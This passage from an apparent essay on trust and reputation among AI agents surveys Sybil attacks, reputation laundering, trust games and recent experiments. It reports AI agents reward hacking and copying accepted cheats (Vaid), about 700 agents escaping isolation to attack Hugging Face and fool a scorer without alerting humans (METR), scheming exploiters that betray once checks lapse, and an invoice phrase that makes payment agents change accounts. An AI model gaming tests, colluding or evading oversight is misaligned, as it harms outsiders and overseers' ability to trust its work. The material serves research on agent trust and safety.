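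What works instead is a kind of hazing. Newcomers "pay their dues" by helping veterans, who sometimes don't help back. In the helping game, a veteran's refusal costs the newcomer 4, so if veterans refuse newcomers a quarter of the time, a new name costs about 1 and cheating no longer pays. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better than this. With their payoffs, where full cooperation earns everyone 1 a round, and with a share α of the players replaced each round, the best possible average is

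1 − α/(2 − α)

That is about 0.95 when 10% of the players turn over each round, and 0.86 when 25% do. The proof requires a large population, turnover below 30% and a small but nonzero rate of mistakes.

This is a stronger reason to distrust strangers than the general worry that agents might deceive. Even with a perfect public record of every name, customers should treat new names somewhat badly, and honest newcomers will suffer for it. The dues must also be in proportion to what an agent could gain by cheating. They are small in the helping game because a cheat gains only 1 per refusal. To be deterred, an agent that could take 1,980 from the importer and vanish would need to lose roughly that much by starting again under a new name, and few honest newcomers could afford such dues.

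Charging an entry fee for each name avoids the waste of mistreating newcomers, but a fee high enough to deter the rich would also keep out the poor. In Friedman and Resnick's example, players stay for ten rounds on average, so each can expect to earn at most about 10. Some players are so wealthy that they mind losing money only a hundredth as much as the others. A fee that deters them must be at least 100, ten times what a poor player could hope to earn by joining. A refundable deposit would be easier on honest agents, but somebody would have to judge who forfeits it.

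### Using many names at once

A deceptive agent can also hold many identities at once and have them praise one another. Mythos 5 did this on a small scale when it created a second false identity to vouch for its malicious code. Douceur (2002) named the practice in *The Sybil Attack* and asked whether computers that interact only through messages could prevent it without a trusted authority. In his model, participants can see identities, such as cryptographic keys, but not the machines behind them.

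The only direct way to prove that two names belong to different machines is to have them do something that one machine couldn't, such as solving two hard puzzles in the same minute. The weakest honest participant must be able to pass the test, so a machine with 1,000 times that participant's resources can pass for 1,000 participants. The tests must also be simultaneous, because otherwise one machine can take them one after another under any number of names.

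Asking established participants to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs ten participants to vouch for it, ten cheats can vouch for an unlimited number of false names. If honest participants test newcomers at different times, even one weak machine can present a different name to each group of ten. With 1,000 honest participants, it could get 100 names accepted.

Douceur concluded that participants could stop the attack only if they had nearly equal resources, tested everyone at once across the whole system, and required more participants to vouch for each identity than there were cheats. He thought these conditions unrealistic for any large system, and they still look unrealistic when one operator runs an agent on a laptop and another rents a data centre. His result doesn't apply where a trusted authority vouches for identities. Many markets have such an authority,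 though not always an obvious one. For example, a system that tells machines apart by their internet addresses depends on whoever assigns the addresses.

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman studied functions that compute reputation scores from a network in which each link shows how much one participant trusts another. Such a function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so that swapping two participants' places also swaps their scores. PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links to them, is symmetric. A function is sybilproof if no participant can rise in the ranking by adding false names and dividing the trust it receives among them. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is sybilproof, apart from trivial ones such as one that gives everyone the same score. As Loiseau presents the result, it holds even if the attacker can add only one false name.

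An attacker with enough names can build a replica of the entire honest network, with one of its own names in the place of the most trusted member. A reputation function that depends only on the pattern of connections has to give that name the same score as the member it copies.

Some asymmetric reputation functions are sybilproof, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes in summarising the theorem. These functions calculate scores from a particular starting point, such as participants the person asking already trusts, and a replica of the network gains nothing if no trust flows into it from that starting point. The theorem therefore doesn't support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that no sybilproof reputation function can exist for language-model agents.

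Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, built such a system for the company Circle. They used 66 million payments that AI agents made for online services between March and August 2026, worth a total of $6.1 million, with a median payment of one cent. Existing scores in markets like this are very easy to fake. *Anduin* cites an estimate that manipulating the median reputation costs $0.0027.

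The system scores a service separately for each buyer. Suppose the importer already spends 50 a month on a translation agent. The translation agent's other customers serve as witnesses, and the stranger earns a score from what those witnesses have paid it. A cheat can invent 1,000 customers for itself and pass money among them for little more than transaction fees. But none of these customers count until they have also paid the translation agent, and the cheat doesn't get that money back. In the strictest version, the cheat has to give away 30 to raise its score by 30, however many names it uses.

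A looser version was better at predicting what buyers wanted. For 23.6% of buyers, its top-ranked service was the one they tried next, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by popularity. Manipulating it cost 20% of what the buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for the standard method of recommending whatever similar customers use. This is good evidence that a reputation system can resist Sybil attacks without anyone checking identities.

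The system would protect the importer less well, because the cost of an attack depends on how much the buyer has already spent. The average buyer in the data had spent about $37, and a thief would profit by paying a fifth of that to steal $80. The system also assumes that the cheat doesn't control any service the buyer already uses, and it measures whether customers buy rather than whether they got what they paid for.

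Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, conjecture that a reputation system can't be widely applicable, independent of any trusted party and resistant to Sybil attacks all at once. Anduin fits the conjecture, since it gives no score to a service that shares no customers with the services the buyer already uses. New services therefore have no score, and new buyers have no scores to rely on.

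### Copies as witnesses

Counting names can mislead even when nobody is cheating. Suppose the importer asks three agents from three different firms to check an invoice and goes with the majority. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time, independently, the majority will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But if all three run the same model and get the same invoices wrong, the majority will be wrong 5% of the time, and the second and third checks add no accuracy.

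This is a realistic worry. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that most of the agents it listed relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Douceur feared that someone who thought they were consulting several machines might be consulting one machine several times. An authority that certified each firm's identity would fix that problem but wouldn't help the importer, because the three firms really are different.

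A standard formula from survey statistics gives the size of the loss. If the results of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then n copies tell a tester as much about the average pass rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents would. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent agents. With a correlation of 0.01 they are worth about 91, and if they always pass or fail together they are worth one. So when a thousand copies pass the same test, the tester has learned little more than that one configuration passes that test. If the configuration is deceptive and recognises the test, all thousand copies will probably recognise it. A tester can get much more out of copies by giving them different tests.

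Agents that share a weakness can also fail at the same time. Suppose that a certain phrase in an invoice makes a payment agent change the account number. Every instance with that configuration may have the same flaw, and a thief who discovers the phrase could use it on all the agent's customers in one afternoon. Human clerks also fall for the same kinds of tricks, but rarely for exactly the same wording. A million successful payments are therefore weaker evidence against a sudden, widespread failure than they seem.

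### What the name refers to

Hu and colleagues doubt that an AI agent's name refers to one stable thing, so their main argument would apply even if each agent kept a single name forever. They compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose distinct personalities may not remember what the others did. The score is attached to the name, but a different personality might take out the next loan. Courts have disagreed for more than a century about how to hold such people responsible, even though each of them, unlike an AI agent, has a single body.

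A language-model agent is an assembly of parts, and its operator can replace any of them without changing the agent's name. New instructions can also produce very different conduct from the same weights. In one experiment, assigning a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic.

Memory is a third weakness. A model's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use, so lessons carry over from one job to the next only through stored notes. The operator can erase these notes, and outsiders can corrupt them. One attack planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate. Hu and colleagues imagine putting an agent in a "virtual jail" by writing into its context that it has been punished. The agent might express remorse and promise to reform, but the lesson would disappear when the context was reset. Finally, instances are interchangeable, so an operator can delete one with a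 bad reputation and start an identical one within seconds.

They set these weaknesses against eight conditions that, in their view, reputation requires.

| What reputation requires | Why the loop needs it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Old ratings have to be about the agent a customer meets now | Parts change under the same name |
| Continuity of behaviour | Past conduct has to predict future conduct | Updates and new instructions change conduct |
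| Repeated dealings | The same agent has to come back | Operators can replace it between jobs |
| Memory | The agent and its community have to remember what happened | Operators can wipe or edit the agent's notes |
| Observability | Others have to see how it behaves | It may behave differently when watched |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad record has to hurt | Punishment leaves no lasting mark on the model |
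| Costly identity | Starting again has to be expensive | New instances and names cost almost nothing |
| Social learning | Others have to learn from an offender's fate | Each instance sees only its own context |

The gaps allow three kinds of reputation laundering. An operator can change an agent's configuration but keep its name, so the new agent inherits a reputation built on 10,000 honest payments it didn't make. An operator can also start again under a new name after a scandal, which is the whitewashing that Friedman and Resnick studied. Or someone can clone a trusted agent, for example by training an imitation on its answers, then alter the clone and profit from its resemblance to the original.

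An agent can also build a good record in hours by doing thousands of tiny jobs, then cheat on a large one. The importer's ten trial payments would be part of that record.

Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to these agents. They would replace it with rules that constrain agents in advance: a cryptographic link between an agent's identity and its configuration, constant monitoring, and automatic shutdown when an agent departs from its declared behaviour.

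### Can reputation still work?

This conclusion is too strong as long as a stable party is responsible for the agent. Hu and colleagues argue that a bad reputation has to be felt, and they cite research on how social exclusion affects the brain. But the arithmetic of the helping game doesn't depend on feelings. It requires only that someone who controls the agent's behaviour loses income when customers leave. An operator fits that description, just as a hotel's owner does when bad reviews drive guests away.

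Hu and colleagues accept much of this. They say that corporate reputation works because shareholders can lose money, executives can face prosecution and employees can lose their jobs, and that sanctioning an AI agent's operator works today when the operator is identifiable. They doubt that this will last. As agents delegate to other agents, the responsible human may take the blame for events that nobody in that position could have understood or controlled. Some agents may have no operator, because other agents started them or because their owners abandoned them. Hu and colleagues think the web is heading this way. They could be right, but the importer can still ask who the stranger's operator is before it asks anything else, and any customer can decline to trust an agent that has no operator.

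An identifiable operator restores several of the conditions in the table. It persists, comes back for more business, keeps its own records and can see what happened to its competitors. It is less able to guarantee that its agents will keep behaving the same way. An honest firm may unknowingly install a model update that makes its agent worse, and a firm's good reputation may cover hundreds of configurations. Operators can also whitewash a bad reputation by setting up a new company, if that is cheap enough.

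Friedman and Resnick proposed a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier as a remedy for names that are easy to replace. An intermediary issues each person at most one for a given community, and cryptography keeps the intermediary from learning which one the person got. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The envelope holds a letter with the applicant's new name, and she signs the outside to show who she is. The intermediary checks that she hasn't applied before and adds its own signature, which the carbon paper copies onto the letter without revealing the name. She can still use ordinary names, but she has no reason to, because other players refuse to help anyone who does. In Friedman and Resnick's model, these identifiers restore almost full cooperation without dues or fees.

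The scheme works only if the intermediary can recognise repeat applicants. That seems feasible for people and perhaps for companies, but hopeless for AI instances, which have nothing like a birth certificate. So a scarce identifier for agents would have to belong to the operator.

Hu and colleagues object that an operator can still replace what is behind a costly identifier. This is true, but an operator that does so to cheat puts the name at risk. In the helping game with w at 0.9, a good name's remaining earnings are worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. If the operator can never get another name, turning the agent into a thief is profitable only when a single theft brings in more than 30. If it could start again under a new name for 1, that threshold would fall to about 4. Scarce names therefore protect against small betrayals, but they won't stop an operator from sacrificing a good name for one big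 theft, which dishonest human firms can do too.

Some direct evidence also indicates that language-model agents respond to reputation. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called RepuNet in a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing problem and an investment game. After each encounter, an agent described its partner's reputation in words, scored it from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay connected. It could also gossip about the partner. Cooperation collapsed in all three settings without RepuNet and survived with it. Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut off the exploiters. Removing any one component of the system reduced cooperation.

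RepuNet shows that a reputation loop can work among agents with fixed weights if a database serves as their memory. The agents did need prompts to judge one another and to think about their own standing, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would care about reputation unprompted. They also preferred to pass on good news about others, whereas people tend to prefer passing on bad news, and this might slow the spread of warnings. The most important criticism, from Hu and colleagues, is that RepuNet leaves out the instability that worries them. Each record belonged to an agent with a fixed ID and name, and no agent tried to discard a name or forge one. RepuNet is evidence that persistent identities help, but it doesn't show whether anyone can provide them on the open internet.

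Agent identifiers, which Hammond and colleagues argue for, are meant to provide them. Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal to attach safety certificates, the deployer's identity and a history of incidents to each identifier, much as an aircraft has a tail number. They object that aircraft don't change overnight, and that modifying one requires a new certificate and leaves physical traces. This is a good reason not to rely on identifiers alone, but they are still worth having. If the importer's stranger stole from someone last week, an identifier that names its operator would at least let the importer find out.

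Early systems for tracking agents' identity and reputation still lack a great deal. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ERC-8004, a proposed standard for identifying agents on the Ethereum blockchain, was still a draft with limited use in early 2026. Because the standard ties an agent's identity to a digital wallet, an operator can replace the agent and keep the reputation, as Hu and colleagues point out. Customers can also leave ratings, but Ramji and colleagues report that they had left fewer than 4,000.

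Hu and colleagues propose closing the gap by resetting an agent's reputation whenever its model, instructions, tools or memory change. They admit it's unclear how small a change should trigger a reset. If every change counted, an agent that keeps notes would be reset after each job and could never build a reputation. But under a looser rule, the operator could hide a change of instructions among routine updates.

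## How trust changes cooperation, for good and ill

If the importer finds a partner with a good record and starts doing business with it, it must decide how closely to watch that partner, and watching costs money. The level of trust between firms may not match how much they cooperate. Two firms can cooperate with very little trust by inspecting every delivery from each other. A firm that pays a fraudster's invoices without reading them trusts the fraudster a great deal but gets no cooperation in return.

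Researchers have often conflated trust with cooperation. In the trust game, a standard experiment in economics, an investor hands money to a stranger, the experimenter multiplies it, and the stranger decides how much to give back. Researchers treat the amount the investor hands over as a measure of trust, but handing over money is also the cooperative move, so the game can't show whether trust produces cooperation. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead measures trust by how much an agent cuts back on paying to check what its partner did. An observer can count these checks without looking inside the agent, so the measure works for both people and language models.

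### A strategy that stops checking

The measure builds on an earlier model from *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020), in which five strategies compete in a repeated version of the helping game. The benefit of helping is smaller in this version, where the helper loses 1 and the partner gains 2. Players also lose some payoff if they check whether their partner really helped. People usually notice when someone helps them, but a shopper can't easily tell whether a sales agent recommended the best product or a more expensive one.

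| Strategy | What it does | When it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Always help | Helps in every round | Never |
| Always refuse | Refuses in every round | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Helps first, then copies the partner's last move | Every round |
| Trusting | Plays tit-for-tat until the partner has helped three more times than it has refused, then simply helps. Returns to tit-for-tat for good if a check finds a refusal | Every round at first, then one round in four |
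| Exploiting | Plays tit-for-tat until the partner starts to trust it, then always refuses | Only at first |

Write R for what mutual help is worth to each agent per round, ε for the cost of a check, θ for the number of rounds before trust begins, and p for the chance of a check after that. Over r rounds with a partner that always returns help, the totals are

tit-for-tat: r × (R − ε)

trusting: r × R − ε × (θ + p × (r − θ))

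With the values that Han and colleagues mostly use (50 rounds, R = 1, ε = 0.25, θ = 3 and p = 0.25), tit-for-tat earns 37.5 and the trusting strategy earns about 46.3. This difference grows when each check reduces the payoff more and when the relationship lasts longer.

Against the exploiting strategy, the trusting one loses 12.5 over the same 50 rounds. Most of that loss comes after it discovers the betrayal, because it goes back to tit-for-tat and keeps losing points on checks of a partner it no longer helps. The exploiter gains only about 10, when it could have gained about 49 by continuing to help.

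To see which strategies last, Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 agents that meet in random pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. An agent copies another with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × d))

where d is how much more the other earns per round and β, set at 0.1, is the strength of the tendency. An agent copies someone who earns 1 more only about 52% of the time, so luck plays a large part. Agents also occasionally try a strategy that nobody else is using. The results are therefore shares of time that the population spends on each strategy.

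When checks don't reduce an agent's payoff, the population uses either tit-for-tat or the trusting strategy most of the time. As the payoff lost per check rises towards 0.3, tit-for-tat declines and the trusting strategy becomes the most common. When the loss is larger, most agents always refuse, because even occasional checks reduce their payoff too much.

In relationships of about 20 rounds, with payoffs multiplied by 1,000, exploiters take over because one betrayal just after trust begins gains them more than the remaining rounds can offset. In longer relationships, the trusting strategy leads even at very high stakes. Trusting agents also have to keep checking their partners at a sensible rate. If checks take little from an agent's payoff and trusting agents hardly ever make them, exploiters multiply and the population cooperates less than it would have without any trusting agents.

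In the short, high-stakes games, adding the trusting and exploiting strategies increased cooperation even though almost no trusting agents survived. The extra cooperation came from exploiters, which help for a few rounds before they betray anyone, whereas agents that always refuse never help. Someone who measured only cooperation would have mistaken the exploiters' early help for an improvement, so it is useful to measure trust separately.

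### A hundred rounds of the helping game

This example uses invented numbers to show how much agents can save by trusting each other and what they risk. The importer's agent and a haulage company's agent review each other's invoices once a day for 100 days. As in the original helping game, a careful review lowers the reviewer's payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 4. An agent that checks whether the other did a careful review lowers its own payoff by 0.5.

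If the haulier's agent is honest and the importer's agent confirms every review, it earns 2.5 a day, or 250 in all. If it confirms the first ten and after that only one in ten, chosen at random, it earns

10 × 2.5 + 90 × (3 − 0.05) = 290.5

Now suppose the haulier's agent is waiting for the checking to lapse. Once it stops doing the reviews, it gets 4 a day where it used to get 3, until a check catches it. The importer's agent then stops helping and the exploiter gets nothing more. With n days left, it can expect 3n from continuing to help, and from refusing it can expect

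4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The exploiter gains by refusing to help only if six or fewer days remain. With six days left, refusing brings in 18.7 and helping 18, but with seven left, refusing brings in 20.9 and helping 21. If it stopped helping on day 11, it would make about 40 from the relationship instead of 270.

| Reviews checked after the tenth | Earnings with an honest partner | Days at the end when refusing pays |
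|---|---|---|
| All | 250 | 1 |
| One in four | 284 | 3 |
| One in ten | 290.5 | 6 |
| One in a hundred | 294.6 | 61 |
| None | 295 | 90 |

Checking one time in ten instead of constantly saves about 40 and adds five risky days. Dropping to one in a hundred saves only another 4 and adds 55 more risky days. A little checking therefore reduces risk a lot, which fits Han and colleagues' finding that the trusting strategy does best at an intermediate rate of checking.

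All this protection depends on the exploiter having future business to lose. An agent that can vanish is a dangerous partner even with a perfect record, because it decides how many rounds remain and the importer doesn't know the number. If it can also come back under a new name, it can build trust for ten rounds, refuse for another ten on average before a check catches it, and start again. That earns it 70 every 20 rounds, or 3.5 a round, while an honest agent that does no checking earns 3. Deterring this cheat would take a charge of 10 for each new name, although a charge of 1 was enough to deter one that betrays its partner immediately.

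The example also assumes, as Han and colleagues do, that a check always gives the right answer. If the haulier's agent could fake a careful review and fool half the checks, checking one time in ten would protect the importer only as well as reliable checks one time in twenty, and refusing would be worthwhile over the last 12 days.

### Milder games and honest mistakes

In the helping game, refusing is always tempting. Perret and colleagues also tried the same five strategies in two milder games. In the snowdrift game, each of two drivers wants the other to clear the road but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, so each wants to help if the other will, but risks turning up alone.

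The trusting strategy was common in all three games, but it increased cooperation mainly where the temptation to refuse was high. It made almost no difference in the stag hunt, where tit-for-tat gets cooperation started and agents that always help, without ever checking, then take over. An importer and a supplier that only need to agree on a file format are in a similar position. Both want the formats to match, so making checks easier would do little for them, but it could matter a lot when one of them has to pay in advance.

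The results change when agents make mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players are helping each other and one refuses by accident, the other retaliates, and that one mistake can disrupt cooperation for many rounds. A trusting agent that checks one round in four will miss most mistakes and keep helping. With occasional mistakes, the trusting and exploiting strategies together increased cooperation in all three games, including the stag hunt. In the harsh game, the increase was largest when agents made mistakes 2% or 3% of the time. Checking only one round in 25 increased cooperation further in the milder games, but reduced it in the harsh one.

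This seems relevant to language-model agents, since honest ones make mistakes too. But part of the benefit may come from the weakness of tit-for-tat. None of the five strategies checks every round and also forgives an occasional refusal. When checks take few resources, an agent that did both might do as well as a trusting agent and be harder to exploit.

Perret and colleagues list other limits. The threshold for trust and the rate of checking are fixed, so agents can't become warier as exploiters spread, and no agent can win back lost trust. The exploiter knows exactly when its partner will start to trust it, which Han and colleagues call the worst case for the trusting strategy. Perret and colleagues compare this exploiter to a scheming AI system, one that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight and then pursues its own goals. Such a system might be less dangerous than the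 model's exploiter if it had to guess when oversight had relaxed, or more dangerous if it were better at hiding from checks.

### Groups of language-model agents

Simple strategies can't show what agents built on language models will do. In an early test, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had such agents play a donor game. Twelve agents running the same model each started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, half of them could give some of their units to a partner, who received double the amount. No two agents met twice, so a donor could not expect a gift back from its partner. Before deciding, a donor saw what its partner had last given to someone else, what that recipient had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

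After the last round, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined the next generation. This continued for ten generations. On average, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and those running GPT-4o became less generous, while those running Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little reliable change. Between the first generation and the tenth, the opening gift in a typical Claude strategy rose from 40% to 62% of the agent's resources, while in a typical GPT-4o strategy it fell from 20% to 6%.

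That opening gift goes to a partner with no record, so it's the closest the game comes to trusting a stranger. Small differences in early generosity may have decided whether cooperation developed. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, and 44% and 47% in the two where it didn't. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold, though five runs are too few to establish one.

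Donors could also punish a partner by spending some of their own resource to destroy twice as much of the partner's. Claude agents hardly ever did this, but their average earnings rose when they had the option. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and greatly reduced their own earnings. So a tool that helps one group enforce cooperation can make another worse off.

The donor game measures cooperation better than it measures trust, because agents see the records automatically and can't choose to check less. It's also unclear why behaviour changed. Selection may have favoured generous agents, or Claude may tend to write more generous strategies whenever it revises old ones. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) repeats this caveat, and its own design includes a comparison without selection to separate the two explanations.

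The ranking of models hasn't held up. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models tested, though the study used a repeated prisoner's dilemma and so isn't a direct replication. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which covers 38 games, reports differences between generations of models as well as between companies.

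Better reasoning doesn't reliably make models more cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* reports that models with explicit reasoning cooperated and enforced norms less, and that groups with more of these models earned less. But van Erven et al. (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, repeated a different group experiment and found that models with reasoning-oriented training did better than general-purpose models of similar size. A model's score in one cooperation game is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat partners in another game, or how its successor will treat partners in any game.

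### How cheating spreads through a team

In the donor game, agents learn from their most successful predecessors, and they can learn bad habits the same way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write code for a problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited tricks to get past the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete, so an honest agent had to submit failing code or report the problem. In the team experiments, agents could read their teammates' code, and an automatic checker usually labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests.

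Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a cheat that had been accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those team figures probably exaggerate the effect of seeing an accepted cheat. The teams produced their own cheats, so agents facing an easily cheated problem were more likely both to see a cheat and to think of one. Vaid also ran a more controlled test, setting how many accepted cheats each agent saw. Seeing one rather than none still made cheating much more common. Among gpt-5.6-luna agents, 44% cheated without seeing a cheat and 96% did after seeing one. The share rose from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1, while gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

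Agents often said they copied a cheat because the checker had accepted it. They relied on that verdict without asking whether the checker's test was sound, which saves effort just as not checking a partner does. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But misplaced trust in the checker can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Vaid also suggests that, when every honest attempt has failed, a teammate's cheat shows an agent a method that works.

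Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. None of the code carried an acceptance label. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

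Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% when honest agents warned the others about the faulty test, compared with 30% when they kept quiet. In smaller teams, 20% of warned agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the checker had already accepted it.

Every task in the study involved a faulty programming test, and Vaid planted the original cheat in most experiments, so the figures are little help in estimating how often such outbreaks start in ordinary work. But a customer who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have badly underestimated how often it would cheat in a team.

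### When cooperation harms outsiders

Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents working for rival firms might cooperate to fix prices, which would harm customers. The helping game leaves out people harmed in this way. Each act of help gives the two agents a combined gain of 3, but if an outsider also lost 5, the three of them would be worse off overall. Trust would then add to the harm, because it lets the agents help each other more often and with less effort.

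METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case from July 2026. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill in which an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. Most were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. The agents gained access to some of Hugging Face's private records.

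These agents were excellent partners by the standards of the helping game. One that was running low on budget gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer then handed out hundreds of assignments. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances but might teach the others something. When one volunteer tried to put off its experiment, another agent pressed it to keep its promise. It reasoned that fairness to the others meant going ahead. METR didn't notice any agents benefiting from others' work without contributing.

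The agents also built some simple safeguards against one another. An agent could ask the group to approve a plan, and others could veto it. When one asked whether it could email a real researcher for access to some data, another objected that this would be manipulation, and the first agent dropped the idea. Anyone could post under any name, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. But METR found that one agent saw a signature, considered verifying it, and acted on the message without doing so.

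Hammond and colleagues expected agents to start out with little reason to trust one another, but these agents relied on strangers almost at once. This doesn't refute the expectation, because about 95% of the agents were instances of one unreleased OpenAI model, and they had the same operator and were all trying to beat the same scorer. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Agents that work for competing firms might be far more suspicious.

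The safeguards did very little to protect Hugging Face. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That resembles the copying in Vaid's experiments, but METR had no comparison group, so it couldn't tell how many agents would have attacked on their own. At least one agent refused to take part. METR searched roughly 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

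METR's investigators had to rely on AI agents whose work they could not fully check. They had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to the agents and spot-checked the results. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under investigation. The spot checks found errors, including an analysis that had left out a large amount of data. METR said that it couldn't rule out deliberate deception by its analysis agents, but that it could not have finished the work in time without them.

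## What experiments show about trust in artificial partners

Like METR's investigators, language models that work in teams have to decide how much of their partners' work to check. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured the models' trust by how much they cut back on checking, much as Perret and colleagues did with simulated strategies.

### An escape room where checking costs a coin

In Chen's game, four agents try to escape from a room by submitting a four-part password. Each part is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle, and each agent gets one puzzle to solve. The agents can't see one another's answers, only who has endorsed the answer to each puzzle. In every round, an agent has three options:

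- It can do nothing.
- It can pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it for itself.
- It can submit a password built from the endorsed answers.

A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password, the game kills an agent at random. Agents that escape score the coins they have left, and the rest score nothing.

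Three of the agents run the model under test. A script controls the fourth, called D, and Chen decides in advance which games D will get wrong. The other agents can infer D's errors only from a check that produces a different answer or a password that fails.

Some models check more than others by habit. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. If a model checks less than its memoryless version after a run of games in which D was always right, Chen counts the difference as trust.

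| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with memory and a reliable D | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 8% |

The first four reductions are clearly larger than chance would produce. The paper's main text reports GPT-5.4 mini's drop as significant, but the appendix reports it as not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking almost as much as if it had just met its teammates.

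It's less clear whom the models had learned to trust, because the totals include checks on the model's other copies as well as on D. Even without memory, GPT-5.1 aimed only about 7% of its checks at D, or roughly one check every five games, so nearly all of its reduction came from checking its own copies less. Opus is a better example of trust in D, since its checks on D fell from about 1.2 a game to about 0.2.

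### After the partner fails

In one version of the experiment, D was right for three games, wrong for two and then right again. Opus had been falling towards its low of 1.3 checks a game, but it averaged 2.5 over the games in which D was right. Sonnet averaged 2.9 over those games, compared with 2.2 when D never failed.

In another version, D failed only once, in the first game. Over the ten reliable games that followed, Opus averaged 2.1 checks a game and GPT-5.1 averaged 1.2. Both rates were higher than with a perfect partner and lower than with no memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as much as its memoryless version did, despite those ten reliable games. Chen concludes that models regain trust more slowly than they first form it. Sonnet doesn't fit this conclusion very well, because it averaged the same number of checks after the early failure as with a D that never failed.

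The models also differed in which teammates they checked. After the single failure, GPT-5.1 raised D's share of its checks from 7% to 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it from 3% to 28%. Opus and Sonnet kept D's share at about a quarter and spread their checks over the whole team, including teammates that had done nothing wrong. If the importer's agent behaved like Opus and Sonnet, one bad haulier would make it more expensive to deal with all the others.

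Sonnet and Opus aimed a larger share of their later checks at a partner that failed twice in a row than at one whose two failures were further apart. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet later aimed 57% of its checks at D, compared with 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly changed.

Chen points out that an agent that only counted failures wouldn't behave this way, since the scattered schedule has just as many failures and a more recent one. Chen thinks the models carry a short story about each partner from game to game, and two failures in a row make a clearer story. That may be right, but the agents may also have sometimes missed the later failure, since they could detect it only by checking D's puzzle or submitting a wrong password. Either explanation suggests that a deceiver would benefit from spacing out its thefts.

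### What the game rewards

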